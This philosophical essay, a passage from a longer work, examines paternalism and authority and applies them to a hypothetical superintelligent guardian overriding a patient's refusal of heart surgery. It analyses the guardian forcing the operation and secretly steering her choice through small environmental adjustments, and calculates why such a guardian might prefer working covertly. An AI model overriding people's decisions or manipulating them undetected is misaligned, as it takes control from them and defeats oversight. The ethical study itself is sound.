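All these verdicts depend on the word "legitimately". Shiffrin says that a full account of paternalism will need an account of autonomy rights, that is, of what people have control over simply because they are agents. Without one, two people could accept her definition and disagree about every example. One might say that Fatima's hearing is her own business, so Rob should lend her the car, while the other might say that the car is Rob's business, so he may keep it for any reason he likes.

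Shiffrin's treatment of children shows how much her theory depends on where the boundary of a person's domain lies. Groll imagines a ten-year-old Fatima whose father won't let her go to the concert. Shiffrin holds that only competent adults can be treated paternalistically, so for her this isn't paternalism, though most people would call it a model case of justified paternalism. She admits that many readers will find her view terribly counterintuitive. Fox notes that Feinberg also speaks of treating children like smaller children. A father who chose his fifteen-year-old's friends would be doing that, even if he chose well. If a child's domain grows with age, Shiffrin's theory needs a boundary for every age.

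Feeling insulted by an intervention can be evidence that the decision was one's own to make, much as Feinberg hoped that readers would recognise their sovereignty in their attitudes towards themselves, but the feeling can't be what makes the decision one's own. If Angus's plan to quit were his business only because Malcolm's help insulted him, the insult would explain the domain, and Shiffrin would have to explain how a true opinion could insult him in the first place.

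Sheintul, following Begon, suggests starting from Martha Nussbaum's list of central human capabilities. Health, education, play, intimate relationships, religion and personal possessions all contribute to a flourishing life, so decisions about them plausibly belong to the person whose life it is. This explains why nobody's domain includes the patient in the next bed. But the list doesn't settle who decides when two people's claims conflict, as Fatima's health and Rob's possessions do over the car keys. And if these decisions are ours because they help us to flourish, an accurate carer who would make us flourish more might ask why they should stay ours. Sheintul's defenders would have to say that deciding for ourselves is part of flourishing, or that we have authority over these matters for some other reason.

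De Marneffe (2012) draws a more precise boundary in *Vice Laws and Self-Sovereignty*. He argues that people have a right of self-sovereignty, which protects important forms of control over their own minds and bodies. He uses it to distinguish criminalising something from refusing to legalise it, two policies that people often confuse. A state criminalises drugs if it punishes people for using them or for possessing small quantities. It legalises them if it has no criminal penalties for making or selling them or for possessing large quantities. It criminalises prostitution if it punishes people for selling sex, and legalises it only if it punishes neither sellers nor brothel owners, paid agents and adult customers. De Marneffe thinks that criminalising either drugs or prostitution violates self-sovereignty, but refusing to legalise them doesn't. Someone can therefore consistently oppose both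 punishing drug users and letting anyone open a shop that sells drugs.

National Prohibition in the United States was roughly this kind of law, since it banned making and selling alcohol but not drinking it. Feinberg's hard-working bachelor could have kept drinking himself into a stupor every evening until his cellar ran out. On de Marneffe's distinction, he would have kept the control that matters most, over what he put into his own body. He might reply that this control is worth little once the cellar is empty. De Marneffe's defenders can answer that the state doesn't owe him a supplier. But they can't just call some kinds of control "important". They also have to say how hard the state can make it to get something before it has taken away control over using it.

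A ban on selling drugs can be paternalistic in Shiffrin's sense if legislators adopt it because they think they can judge what is good for drug users better than the users can. Such a ban can therefore intrude on people's proper domain, as Shiffrin conceives it, without violating their self-sovereignty, as de Marneffe conceives it. The legislators could not say that they were only declining to take part, because punishing a dealer involves much more than refusing to enforce his contracts.

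Malcolm's shopping resembles a ban on sales. He left Angus free to smoke anything he could get and interfered only with what the shops had to offer. If personal authority extends no further than de Marneffe's right, Malcolm did not intrude on it. Neither would a much more powerful carer who controlled everything that reached the shelves but never touched anyone or punished them for what they consumed.

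## The adviser who is always right: whether accuracy gives authority

Feinberg and Shiffrin both assume that a decision can remain yours even when somebody else would make it better. Joseph Raz's theory of authority challenges this. Retirement saving is a good test case, because most people care more about having enough money than about choosing the fund themselves.

Suppose you have saved $100,000. If you manage it yourself, you will earn 4 per cent a year and have about $219,000 in twenty years. If you follow a financial adviser's instructions, you will earn 7 per cent and have about $387,000. Her instructions always leave her clients better off, even after subtracting the satisfaction they would have got from running their own affairs and their annoyance at losing it. You once gave her your login so that she could prepare your tax return. May she use that login to move your money without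 asking you?

### The normal justification thesis

Raz thinks an authority has to serve the people it governs. His test is the normal justification thesis (*The Morality of Freedom*, 1986, quoted in McBride's *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*, 2011). According to this thesis, the normal way to show that A has authority over B is to show that B would probably comply better with the reasons that already apply to B by accepting A's directives as binding and trying to follow them than by trying to follow those reasons directly.

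Accepting a directive as binding means letting it replace at least some of your own reasons. If you weigh the adviser's instruction alongside your hunches about the market, you are treating it as advice. Star and Delmas (2011), in *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*, illustrate the difference with a speed limit. A driver who tries to work out the fastest safe speed for herself will do worse in the long run than one who sticks to the limit. On Raz's theory, that gives her a genuine reason to keep to the limit and stop making her own calculations.

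The theory also restricts what an authority may command. Directives should rest on reasons that already apply to the person who receives them, so the adviser couldn't order you into a fund merely because it pays her a commission. Her authority would also cover only what she is good at, so she might have authority over your pension but not your diet.

If the thesis applies to your savings, you can't answer the adviser by saying that the savings are yours to manage. Whoever would manage them better should direct them, and that is the adviser. Feinberg's threshold, above which extra wisdom gives nobody a claim to rule anybody else, would no longer protect you. McBride notes that Raz regards the thesis as only the normal way to establish authority, neither necessary nor sufficient for it, but the adviser's case looks about as normal as it could be.

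### Matters it is better to decide for yourself

Raz's *The Problem of Authority* (2006), which revises his theory in places, includes an independence condition. This condition limits even an expert's authority to matters on which conforming to reason is better than deciding for oneself without an authority's help. Most people would rather choose a spouse themselves, and risk choosing badly, than defer to an infallible matchmaker, but hardly anyone feels that way about choosing between two pension funds.

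Star and Delmas find Raz's wording a little unclear, and an accurate adviser's authority depends heavily on what it means. It may mean that we should compare the value of deciding for yourself with the value of getting the decision right. If running your own investments is worth $30,000 to you over the twenty years, you would be exempt from the authority of an adviser who could gain you $20,000, but not from one who could gain you $168,000. On this reading, a better adviser could direct more of your life, and a good enough matchmaker might eventually acquire authority over whom you marry.

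Alternatively, some kinds of decision might be exempt however much an expert could improve them. The matchmaker's skill would then make no difference, and Raz's condition would work like Feinberg's border. But it would protect fewer choices, since Feinberg protects trivial choices as firmly as important ones, while Raz protects only those that people have good reason to make for themselves. Your savings are not exempt on either interpretation, because we have supposed that being right about them matters more than deciding for yourself.

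### Foolish but not answerable

Stephen Darwall invented a case much like this one as an objection to Raz. He imagines that he would provide better for his retirement if he followed a financial expert's directives, and that the value of making his own choices doesn't outweigh that benefit. The case seems to satisfy Raz's normal justification thesis, but Darwall thinks the expert obviously has no authority over him.

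Advice doesn't carry the accountability that Darwall associates with demands. Suppose you ignore your financial adviser and put everything into gold. She can call you a fool and stop working for you, but it would be strange for her to demand an explanation, blame you for disobedience or offer to forgive you. A sergeant could reasonably do all three to a private who refused to do ten push-ups. As Darwall explains in *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint* (2007), someone who advises you to take your medicine only has to be right that it would do you good.

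Raz's thesis shows that you would do well to obey the adviser, but not that you owe her obedience. Raz can't easily dismiss this objection as a product of Darwall's theory. He says in *The Morality of Freedom* that exercising authority involves appealing to a duty to obey, so, as McBride points out, the objection works in Raz's own terms.

Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, concludes that better compliance with reasons is the wrong kind of reason for authority. Similarly, if someone pays you to believe that the moon is hollow, the money makes the belief worth having, but it isn't evidence about the moon. An extra $168,000 likewise makes it worth treating the adviser's word as binding, without actually making it binding.

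Star and Delmas side with Raz on the criticism they consider Darwall's best. They would define practical authority more thinly than Raz or Darwall does, as normative authority over action rather than belief, and leave open whether accountability comes with it. The adviser may well have authority in this sense. But since such authority need not include a right to your obedience, you could admit that she has it and still tell her to stay out of your account.

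### Once she has told you

Raz (2010), in *On Respect, Authority & Neutrality*, agrees that Darwall's expert has no practical authority but denies that she is a counterexample. When she tells Darwall which fund to choose, and he believes her because she is an expert, he knows what to do as well as she does. She no longer knows better than he does, so the normal justification thesis isn't satisfied. McBride finds two principles behind this reply:

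- If an instruction leaves you knowing as much as the person who gave it about what to do, the thesis is not satisfied on that matter.
- Someone can have authority over you only if you are able to know that she knows better.

With traffic laws, by contrast, there may be no correct side of the road for a driver to learn about until the legislature chooses one. The adviser would resemble a legislature if a hundred clients could get a lower fee by all joining the same fund and two funds were equally good, because her naming one would help make it the right choice. But when she merely picks out the best fund, Raz's reply gives her only a claim to be believed.

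This suits the sovereignty view well if you listen to the adviser, but less well if you don't. Suppose you believe her when she tells you not to sell during a crash, but you panic and sell anyway. You know what she knows, but the thesis is about complying with reasons, and you might comply better if you had learned to treat her word as an order. Or suppose her perfect record is public and you refuse to look at it. You could know that she knows better, but you haven't come to share her knowledge, so she seems to have an authority over you that she lacks over clients who trust her more. This odd result matters because weak-willed and stubborn people are the ones paternalists most want to help.

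### What makes her boss

In *Democratic Authority*, the political philosopher David Estlund (2008) calls the mistake of inferring authority from knowledge the expert/boss fallacy. He answers the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He defines authority as the moral power to require or forbid actions by commanding them. It makes sense to defer to a doctor who knows more than we do, he says, but the doctor's right to treat us comes mainly from our consent. Similarly, the adviser's record is an excellent reason to hire her, and you could give her authority over your savings by hiring her.

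Estlund defended the point against the economist Bryan Caplan in an exchange about whether economists should have more votes. In Cato Unbound (2006), he said that the argument for giving them more votes lacked a premise connecting expertise with authority. In *On Bosses* (2006), he added that his question isn't rhetorical, since some bosses can answer it, but that "because I know best" isn't a satisfactory answer. Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that this answer, if accurate, seems a lot more satisfactory than "because there are more of us".

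Caplan's reply has some force in politics, where a country can have only one tax law and somebody's opinion has to prevail. But your pension doesn't need a common policy, so the adviser has to justify taking the decision away from the person who already has it. She can't do that by showing that she would rule better than a majority.

Raz can also answer Estlund's question, since the normal justification thesis is a premise connecting expertise with authority. Estlund resists such premises in politics because he holds that a justification for authority must be acceptable to every reasonable point of view, and that reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. Even if the pope has a "pipeline to God's will", he says, it doesn't follow that anyone may coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine.

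This is a good reply to a church or a party of economists, but it is much weaker against an adviser who has never been wrong and whose forecasts anyone can check. If nobody could reasonably doubt her, reasonable doubt can't be the reason she lacks authority. Darwall's objection is more useful here because it would apply even if you agreed with everything the adviser said about the market.

### From a duty to obey to a right to take

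Suppose Raz is right after all and the adviser has authority over your investments. You would have a duty to move the money when she told you to, but it wouldn't follow that she may log in and move it herself.

Estlund thinks that people can come under authority without agreeing to it if they would be wrong to refuse. In his example, a flight attendant tells a passenger called Joe to do as she says after a plane crash, and he refuses. Estlund thinks that Joe must obey her even if she makes a minor mistake, such as sending him for bandages when it would be wiser to secure the drinking water first. If refusing released Joe from her authority, he would escape a duty by behaving despicably.

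The adviser could use this argument only if it would be morally wrong to refuse her. Perhaps it would be if your children depend on your savings. You might also have a duty to accept if, as Arneson thinks, people are trustees of their own lives. But if nobody else will suffer and you owe yourself no such duty, refusing is merely foolish, and that doesn't give her authority over you.

Even a wrongful refusal can keep its force. Estlund imagines someone who has borrowed your car several times but won't lend you hers for a trip to the cinema, though she isn't using it. She is wrong to refuse, but you may not take the car. He says the same about a refusal to be touched. But if your flatmate never lets you play the stereo, you may eventually ignore her. Estlund admits that he doesn't know exactly where the line falls. He suggests it may matter that overriding the first two refusals interferes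 with somebody's person or property, whereas authority itself only creates a duty and permits no interference. Your savings are much more like the car than the stereo, because using them without your consent interferes with your property.

Raz also separates authority from justified force. In an example that Star and Delmas quote, he imagines knocking out people with dangerous diseases and locking them up to protect the public. He may be justified, but he isn't exercising authority over them. Likewise, the adviser might be justified in moving your money if the gain were large enough, but you could still have a complaint.

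She could still question whether you have the right. She might say that her clients' control over their accounts exists for their benefit, and that yours is costing you $168,000. Whether she is correct depends on what rights are for.

### If rights serve your interests

Raz is also a leading defender of the interest theory of rights. In *The Morality of Freedom* he holds that a person has a right when, other things being equal, some aspect of that person's well-being is a sufficient reason for holding others to be under a duty. The theory explains why rights are worth having, why newborn babies, who can't demand or decide anything, have a right not to be hurt, and why you have rights over your savings but none over the number of leaves on a stranger's tree. If a supposed right did nobody any good, it would be hard to say why people should make sacrifices to respect it.

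On a crude version of the theory, you have the right to control your money only when controlling it is best for you. You therefore lose that right whenever an adviser correctly judges that controlling it isn't best for you. Feinberg would recognise this as the view that treats a person's right as only a means to that person's good.

Raz's definition is less crude because it refers to an aspect of your well-being rather than the whole. Your interest in running your own affairs might be enough to give the adviser a duty not to interfere, even though your interest in a comfortable retirement supports interfering. If her duty survives when the retirement interest is the weightier one, she does you a pro tanto wrong by moving the money. On the interest theory, her accuracy would then affect whether she is justified, but not whether she wrongs you.

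An interest theorist has to explain why you still have a complaint about losing control when a larger benefit outweighs the loss. A dentist's drilling sets back your interest in avoiding pain for the sake of your interest in keeping your teeth. You have no complaint about the pain if you gave him permission. But if he drilled without permission, that is your main complaint, and you would still have it if the drilling were painless. The theorist therefore has to treat the loss of control differently from the pain, although a larger benefit outweighs both. She could say that control is a special interest because others can respect it only by leaving the decision to you. But this seems to assume that the decision is yours, which the interest was supposed to explain.

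Another defence of the theory resembles Dworkin's case for a rule against all interventions. Your right could rest on the interests people generally have in a rule that gives adults control of their savings, even if you would gain from an exception.

This protects you from the adviser while she is rare or hard to identify. Once everyone can tell who she is, though, a better rule is easy to write. It would forbid anyone to move another person's money without permission, except an adviser with a perfect record. If people's interests are all that justify the old rule, they favour replacing it. You would lose your right once good advisers were no longer scarce, even though you had done nothing differently.

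People also vary in how much they care about control. Someone who dreads financial letters and leaves them unopened for months might be relieved that the adviser had dealt with everything. The interest theory suggests that the adviser wrongs this client very little, if at all. Many people will accept that, but the theory seems to make the client's say over her money depend on how much she enjoys having that say. A person who hates dealing with money may still care deeply about being asked.

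### If rights express your status

On a status theory, you have the right because of what you are, not because of what the right does for you. Warren Quinn, in *Actions, Intentions, and Consequences* (1989), argues that people should have the main say over their own bodies and minds because these are parts of them. He thinks denying them that say would be a grave indignity, whether or not this promoted welfare. If your right to control your savings has a similar basis, the adviser can't remove it by pointing to the $168,000, because it never depended on your investing well.

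The theory's best evidence is what people can do with their rights. Darwall describes a claim right as an individual's standing to demand something of others and to hold them accountable. You can insist that the adviser keep out of your account, and if she doesn't, you can claim compensation, excuse her from paying it, or forgive her. You can also give her permission, which would change what she may do even if she were a terrible adviser and the investment were bad for you. If a right only protected your interests, it would be surprising that you could waive it for no good reason.

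Darwall also describes a man who carefully avoids stepping on other people's feet but denies that anyone has the authority to demand this of him. The adviser would be like him if she always asked her clients first, but only because she had calculated that this made them happiest. A status theorist can object that she doesn't recognise their right to decide. Bob could make the same objection when his doctor decided that he might refuse the feeding tube.

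Respecting your status usually means giving up less than the adviser suggests, because she can ask your permission. If you agree, you get the $168,000 and keep your right to decide. A client who leaves letters unopened can sign an agreement letting her handle everything. People who refuse, and those she can't reach before an opportunity passes, may lose a great deal. A status theorist has to say that the adviser should at least hesitate while someone ruins his old age through a mistake she could correct in a minute, and that she wrongs him if she corrects it without hesitating, even though he may thank her when he is seventy.

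The source of this status is also hard to identify, since Darwall can't derive it from the good it does. Star and Delmas observe that Darwall defines authority, valid demands, accountability and the reasons that demands create in terms of one another, and holds that nothing outside this circle can establish any of them. Darwall instead argues that anyone who makes a demand already presupposes that both parties have some authority as free and rational persons. This argument would apply to an adviser who ordered you to sell, but less obviously to one who quietly logs in, because she demands nothing. She presumably expects you to pay her fee, which commits her to thinking that you can each make claims on the other, but not that your claims extend to your investments.

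Thomas Nagel, in *Personal Rights and Public Space* (1995), suggests that we would be worse off without such rights, which gives us a reason to think we have them. He admits that the argument is curious, since things aren't usually true because it would be better if they were. The argument doesn't justify the adviser's interference, even if it makes the status of having these rights one more benefit for her to weigh. Having that status means that others may not do certain things to you, so she can't give you more of it by doing them. If she moves the money, she ignores your status but doesn't remove it.

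Money is a harder case for the theory than blood or surgery. Quinn's argument is about bodies and minds, which are parts of a person regardless of the law. Your savings are yours because of rules about wages, banks and contracts, and different rules might have sent part of your pay straight to a pension fund under the adviser's control. She could then have invested it without asking you and without using anything of yours. It is much harder to imagine rules under which Dr Shulman could have transfused Malette without using anything of hers.

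## The superintelligent guardian: the accounts applied

A financial adviser who is always right still knows only about money. A superintelligent guardian would know more than any human about money, medicine and everything else, and would use that knowledge for our benefit.

Take Ines, a retired piano tuner of seventy-one with a narrowing heart valve. She will live about twelve more good years if she has the valve replaced and about two if she doesn't. Ines believes these figures but refuses the operation, because she spent months in a hospital while her husband was dying and never wants to sleep in one again. The guardian thinks she is making a mistake, and it is right. Even counting the pain of recovery and her fury at being overruled, she would be much better off with a new valve.

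The guardian has three options. It could sedate Ines and replace the valve. It could rearrange her surroundings until she changed her mind, without touching anything she has a right to. Or it could tell her what it thinks and accept her refusal.

### What we have to suppose

We stipulate all of the guardian's virtues. It cares about Ines for her own sake and is far more capable than any human. It is correct about her welfare, which assumes that there is a truth about whether the longer life would be better for her. It is also correct that she lets bad memories count for too much, and that her refusal is informed and voluntary. Soft paternalists therefore have no grounds for overriding her refusal, though the same guardian would find factual mistakes behind many other people's choices.

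No existing AI system is like this. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its AI model Claude to behave, warns that a version of Claude could turn out to have harmful values or mistaken views because training is so imperfect. Even Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous writer who thinks AIs are already nicer than people, says in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026) that current ones lack consistent and stable preferences.

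We can suppose that the guardian is right without supposing that anyone could tell. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that theories of government assume that those who govern and those they govern have roughly equal understanding. Raz, for example, doesn't require people to follow an authority's reasoning, but on Rost's reading they must be able to judge its record, and a large enough gap in ability threatens even that. Ines could check the guardian's forecasts about heart valves against what happens to other patients. But she couldn't check its claim that twelve years with a hospital stay are better for her than two without one, and the guardian couldn't prove this to her even if it was right, because nobody lives both lives.

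### The forced operation

The accounts agree most about the operation. On Feinberg's account, Ines's body is hers to govern and her refusal is voluntary, so the guardian violates her sovereignty however wise it is. On Ripstein's, it uses her body for a purpose she hasn't authorised. On Shiffrin's, it substitutes its judgment for hers on a matter that is hers to control. Enoch would say that her autonomy is a reason for the guardian not to act on the fact that surgery would be good for her. Darwall would say that the guardian treats her demand as just another fact about the patient.

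Quong would also condemn the operation, but the accuracy objection fully applies because the guardian's low opinion of how Ines is deciding is true. Its opinion of everyone else, including her surgeon, is not much higher. On Cornell's account, operating on someone against her will clearly expresses a claim to know better. Whether that claim insults Ines depends on whether it can be insulting when it comes from a superintelligent guardian.

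Ten extra years are a large benefit to weigh against Ines's complaint. Feinberg would not count that benefit, but Arneson would. He might also say that Ines has a duty not to waste her life, although spending her last two years as she likes is less obviously a waste than the case of Tom and his rabbit.

### Twelve small adjustments

Now suppose the guardian runs the hospital's appointments, the concert hall's bookings and much else in the town, all with the town's permission. It seats Ines beside a woman who had the same operation in the spring and has just returned from walking in the Alps. The best surgeon is free during the week of a cruise Ines is considering, so the guardian lets another customer have the last cabin. It puts a new clinic, with a pleasant garden, on the street where she buys her bread. It tells no lies, and Ines has no right to any particular neighbour, cabin or street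 plan. After a few weeks she books the operation, believing she has simply changed her mind.

Each adjustment can be tiny. Say that Ines begins with a 5 per cent chance of agreeing, which is odds of 1 to 19, and that each adjustment multiplies the odds by 1.5. After *n* adjustments the odds are

1.5ⁿ / 19.

One adjustment raises her chance of agreeing from 5 per cent to about 7 per cent, a change nobody would notice. Eight adjustments raise it to about 57 per cent, and twelve to about 87 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show how a being that predicts people well could get its way without ever appearing to interfere.

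Ripstein has no objection, since the guardian uses only what it is entitled to use. Cornell doesn't either, because nobody is in a position to notice the message that Ines can't be trusted to decide. Feinberg's verdict depends on whether twelve well-chosen coincidences amount to manipulation, which his theory doesn't settle. None of the adjustments crosses the border around her body, her property or her decision, which she still makes herself, but he denies that benevolent meddlers have any right to manipulate people. Darwall's theory gives no verdict unless Ines has made a relevant demand. She told the guardian not to operate, and it hasn't. If she had also told it not to influence her secretly, it would be ignoring her authority, provided her authority extends that far.

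Shiffrin would probably say that the guardian has circumvented Ines's agency, as Malcolm circumvented Angus's. Groll's account gives the same result, because it holds that each person has a right to be the only one who acts solely for her own good. Enoch's account does too, because the guardian acts on the reason that Ines's autonomy excludes. Quong would also condemn the adjustments, for the same reason he condemns the operation, and his account faces the same difficulty in both cases.

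The guardian has a good reply to some of these complaints. Somebody has to sit next to Ines, and the guardian knows how she will decide with each possible neighbor. Seating her beside a man whose brother died in surgery makes her more likely to refuse. A rule against influencing her choice is therefore useless to a guardian that controls the seating and foresees the results.

Enoch can answer this better than most, because an exclusionary reason limits what the guardian may act on, not what it may cause. The guardian can fill the seats in order of booking, knowing how that will turn out, as long as it gives Ines's valve no weight in the decision. In Malcolm's case it seemed suspicious that the same purchase could be innocent or wrong depending on the buyer's motive. Here every arrangement has a foreseeable effect on Ines, so the guardian's reason for choosing one is almost the only thing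 that could distinguish managing her from running a concert hall. Anyone still persuaded by the case of Alfred and the poison must say that she has no complaint.

The adjustments also cause trouble for people who want to weigh rights against benefits. Let the new valve be worth 10 to Ines, and let her right weigh 5 against surgery by force but only 1 against a few convenient coincidences. If honest advice leaves her with her original 5 per cent chance of agreeing, the balances are:

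| What the guardian does | Chance she has the operation | Expected benefit | Weight of the right | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operates by force | 1 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Makes twelve adjustments | 0.87 | 8.7 | 1 | 7.7 |
| Advises her | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

An accurate guardian that weighed things this way would nearly always prefer to work in secret. Advice would beat the adjustments only if her right against them had a weight of more than 8.2. That would mean a contrived seating plan wrongs her more than being drugged and cut open, which is hard to believe. Defenders of weighing can accept the result, or they can also count the damage such methods would do to people's trust in the guardian. But trust suffers only if people find out, and a guardian this capable would know whether they were going to.

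### Taking no for an answer

If the guardian advises Ines and accepts her refusal, she dies about two years later of something it could have prevented. On Feinberg's, Ripstein's, Shiffrin's and Enoch's accounts, it has not wronged her. Quong's definition exempts warnings that supply missing information, but Ines already has the information. Oddly, then, a guardian that argues with her because it expects her to decide badly seems to meet both of his conditions. His defenders could answer that arguing with people treats them as able to respond to reasons, which is hardly demeaning.

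On Groll's account, it matters why the guardian gave way. Unlike Bob's doctor, it can't have found that her wishes make forgoing surgery better for her, since it has already counted them and surgery is still better. It may be treating her refusal as an order, or it may have given way for a reason unrelated to her, such as avoiding paperwork.

Much depends on how hard the guardian is allowed to try to persuade Ines. If it is clever enough to talk anyone into anything, a conversation with it could be as effective as the twelve adjustments and no more respectful. *Humble Superintelligence* (Schwitzgebel 2026) suggests that a well-designed AI would present information and arguments without coercion, set out both sides evenhandedly, and ideally bring in other superintelligent systems that disagree with it. Ines would then hear the best case for refusing surgery as well as the best case for having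 it. If the guardian is right, the case for refusing is weaker, but she could compare the two.

Some advice may be impossible to give. Conitzer illustrates this in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* with fictional memoirs by humans who serve ants. In one memoir, the humans are only allowed to inform the ants. They can tell them where food and predators are but can't explain infectious disease, and a fungus kills the ants while the humans look on. In another, the ant hill is a "sacred concept" that the humans may not alter, but they can do anything elsewhere, so they fill the galaxy with laboratories devoted to the ants' safety. In a third, a council of humans tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood physics.

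Conitzer writes about how to instruct a superintelligent AI. He doubts that any arrangement is completely satisfactory, but his memoirs fit the accounts surprisingly well. The humans who are allowed only to inform act as the guardian does when it advises Ines. The untouched ant hill resembles Feinberg's border, and the laboratories show how much a guardian could do outside it. The council relies on something like the after-the-fact consent that Chwang allows, but the ants will never be able to give it.

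They also suggest a way in which the guardian's ability might matter. By Feinberg's threshold, Ines is competent if she can manage the decisions in front of her, and she can understand a heart valve. If the guardian offered her a treatment that no human concept fits, she might fall below the threshold for that decision without becoming any less able. Her refusal would then be less informed than her refusal of the valve, but the guardian still wouldn't have permission to go ahead, because a patient who can't understand what she is agreeing to can't authorise it.

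Something is wrong even when the guardian advises Ines and leaves her alone, according to a theory of freedom that Rost discusses. The political philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination, and says that one agent dominates another by having the capacity to interfere arbitrarily, whether or not it ever does. If the guardian could have operated on Ines and nothing under human control would have stopped it, she got her way only because it let her. The guardian's accuracy doesn't change this, since even a perfectly benevolent ruler dominates by Pettit's standard. But this complaint is about her situation, not about anything the guardian did to her, so the remedy would be to limit its power rather than improve its behaviour.

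The table gives each account's answer to whether the guardian wrongs Ines, leaving aside whether it is justified.

| Account | Forced operation | Twelve adjustments | Advice, then acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quong | Yes, but his argument fails if the judgment is true | The same | No, unless arguing with her is already demeaning |
| Cornell | Yes, if the claim to know better is insulting | No, because nobody receives the message | No, unless the advice is condescending |
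| Enoch | Yes | Yes, because of the reason it acts on | No |
| Feinberg | Yes | Unclear, depending on what counts as manipulation | No |
| Ripstein | Yes | No | No |
| Shiffrin | Yes | Probably, because it circumvents her agency | No |
| Darwall | Yes | Silent, unless she has demanded to be left alone | No, if it accepts her refusal as a demand |

### Superiority in another kind of being

Cornell's answer about the operation depends on whether a true claim to know better can insult Ines when the claimant isn't human. People don't usually mind being worse than a bloodhound at following a scent. A chess player who would be stung if a rival offered to finish her game may not care that her phone plays better than both of them. Insults of this kind seem to depend on comparison with people we think of as our peers, and something outside that group doesn't lower anyone's standing within it by being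 better than all of them.

The comparative version of Quong's argument is weaker here, because the guardian isn't a fellow citizen who sets itself above the others, and it knows better than Ines only in the way it knows better than everyone. The non-comparative version applies to any kind of guardian, but it still has trouble with true judgments. It is unclear how Cornell's theory applies. The guardian implies as much superiority as anyone could, which should make its claim very insulting, but Cornell gives no example in which one party really is wiser about everything.

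The guardian's policy can also reintroduce the comparison with other people. Suppose that Ines's sister has the same condition, decides sensibly, and receives only advice. If the guardian forces treatment only on people who choose badly, anyone given a new valve by force will know that she has been judged to be one of them, and so will her neighbours.

The chess player may not mind that her phone plays better than she does, but she would mind if it moved her pieces, because it's her game. Her objection doesn't depend on how well the phone plays or what kind of thing it is.

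A guardian can also demean Ines without being wrong about any of her abilities. Schwitzgebel imagines a Daoist superintelligence that views humans much as a nature lover views wild animals, letting life take its sometimes painful course instead of intervening for their supposed benefit. Such a guardian would leave Ines's valve alone. But a nature lover who leaves a sick deer alone doesn't think the deer has the right to decide, and Ines could reasonably object to a guardian that honoured her refusal without thinking she had that right. A reader objected that this attitude could also slide into managing people invisibly, and Schwitzgebel was inclined to agree. The guardian demeans Ines by believing that she has no more say over her life than a deer has. If she does have more say, that belief is false, so an accurate guardian would not hold it.

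### Whether a machine can trespass

A flood can ruin a house without trespassing, and a cat that sleeps on a stranger's bed doesn't wrong the stranger. Neither can ask permission or understand that the place belongs to someone. If the guardian were like the flood, Ripstein and Darwall couldn't say it wronged Ines, however much it did to her.

But we have supposed that the guardian understands her refusal better than most people would, and can act on it. That seems to be enough for both accounts to apply. Ripstein's requires an agent that can use things for purposes and respect someone else's authority over them. Feinberg bases a person's sovereignty on what she is, regardless of what intrudes, just as a country's waters remain its own when pirates, whom no state recognises, sail into them.

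Darwall asks for more, because on his account a demand makes the other party accountable. It isn't obvious how Ines could hold a superintelligence to account. Rost divides accountability into access to an institution's reasoning, the ability to require it to justify itself, and the ability to impose consequences on it. The guardian might escape all three. Yet a burglar who is never caught still owes his victim an apology, so the guardian could have a duty even if nobody can enforce it. Darwall's theory can apply to the guardian if it can understand a complaint and regard the complaint as a reason to answer for what it has done.

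If no machine, however capable, really acts or understands, the guardian can't wrong Ines, but the people who built it and set it to work can. A surveyor who sends a drone over his neighbour's fence doesn't escape liability just because the drone isn't a person. Ines would still have a complaint about the operation, but against a company or a town council.

### Anthropic's and Microsoft's rules

Companies that build AI already have to decide what their models should do when a user is making a mistake. Askell and colleagues say that Claude should respect a user's right to make decisions "within their own life and purview". For example, if a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude may voice its concerns but should then try to fix it as the user wants.

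This resembles Shiffrin's domain view. "Purview" covers matters that are legitimately the user's to control, which include a piece of code as well as a body, and the rule applies even when Claude is right about the bug. But autonomy is one of several considerations they want Claude to balance, along with the user's long-term wellbeing. The right they describe therefore looks more like one that counts against interference but can be outweighed than like Feinberg's absolute right.

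Other passages fit different accounts. Anthropic wants Claude to treat people as "intelligent adults who are capable of determining what is good for them", which is close to Quong's concern with how we regard each other's abilities. If the phrase means that people can judge their own good as well as Claude could, a guardian would have to keep up the kind of fiction Turner complains about. If it means that they are capable enough to be left in charge, it matches Feinberg's threshold. Anthropic also says that people see various forms of paternalism and moralizing "as disrespectful", which supporters of either family of accounts could accept. The charge of condescension comes from a commentary, *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, which interprets Anthropic's advice against overcaution as ruling out needlessly preachy, paternalistic or condescending replies. This is closest to Cornell's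 account because it concerns how a reply comes across.

The constitution's rule about human oversight has a different basis. Askell and colleagues ask Claude not to undermine legitimate oversight "even if Claude is confident in its reasoning", because its values or views might be mistaken and people need to be able to correct them. They limit this priority to the current period of AI development. Much of the reason for it would disappear if a guardian were reliably correct, whereas the rule about a person's own purview doesn't depend on the chance that Claude is wrong.

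Lawfare, a publication on law and security, calls the constitution's even-handedness recognisably Rawlsian and notes that many ethical traditions put family or community above individual autonomy. Giving them that priority affects where a person's purview ends. Ines's children might think that a decision to leave them ten years early belongs to the whole family. A guardian that adopted their view would still need permission to operate, but from the rest of the family as well as from Ines.

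Microsoft published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for its own models in September 2026. Bishop (2026) reports that the code bars the models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (*Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). Reece (2026) quotes its opening premise that "people matter more than AI" and that the purpose of technology is to advance human civilisation and flourishing. Microsoft AI's earlier *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* described the company's goal as AI that always serves people and has limited autonomy.

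The ban on resisting shutdown gives people authority over the machine, but it doesn't give Ines authority over her own treatment. A model that would accept shutdown at any moment could still arrange her life until someone ordered it to shut down. The rule comes closest to Pettit's concern, since it limits what a model can do against human wishes. The ban on hidden reasoning would help her more directly. A guardian that had to show why it chose her seat at the concert could hardly make twelve adjustments without her finding out, and Cornell's account would then apply to them. The premise about flourishing doesn't protect her, because the guardian acts for the sake of her flourishing and agrees that she matters more than it does.

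### Handing over and holding back

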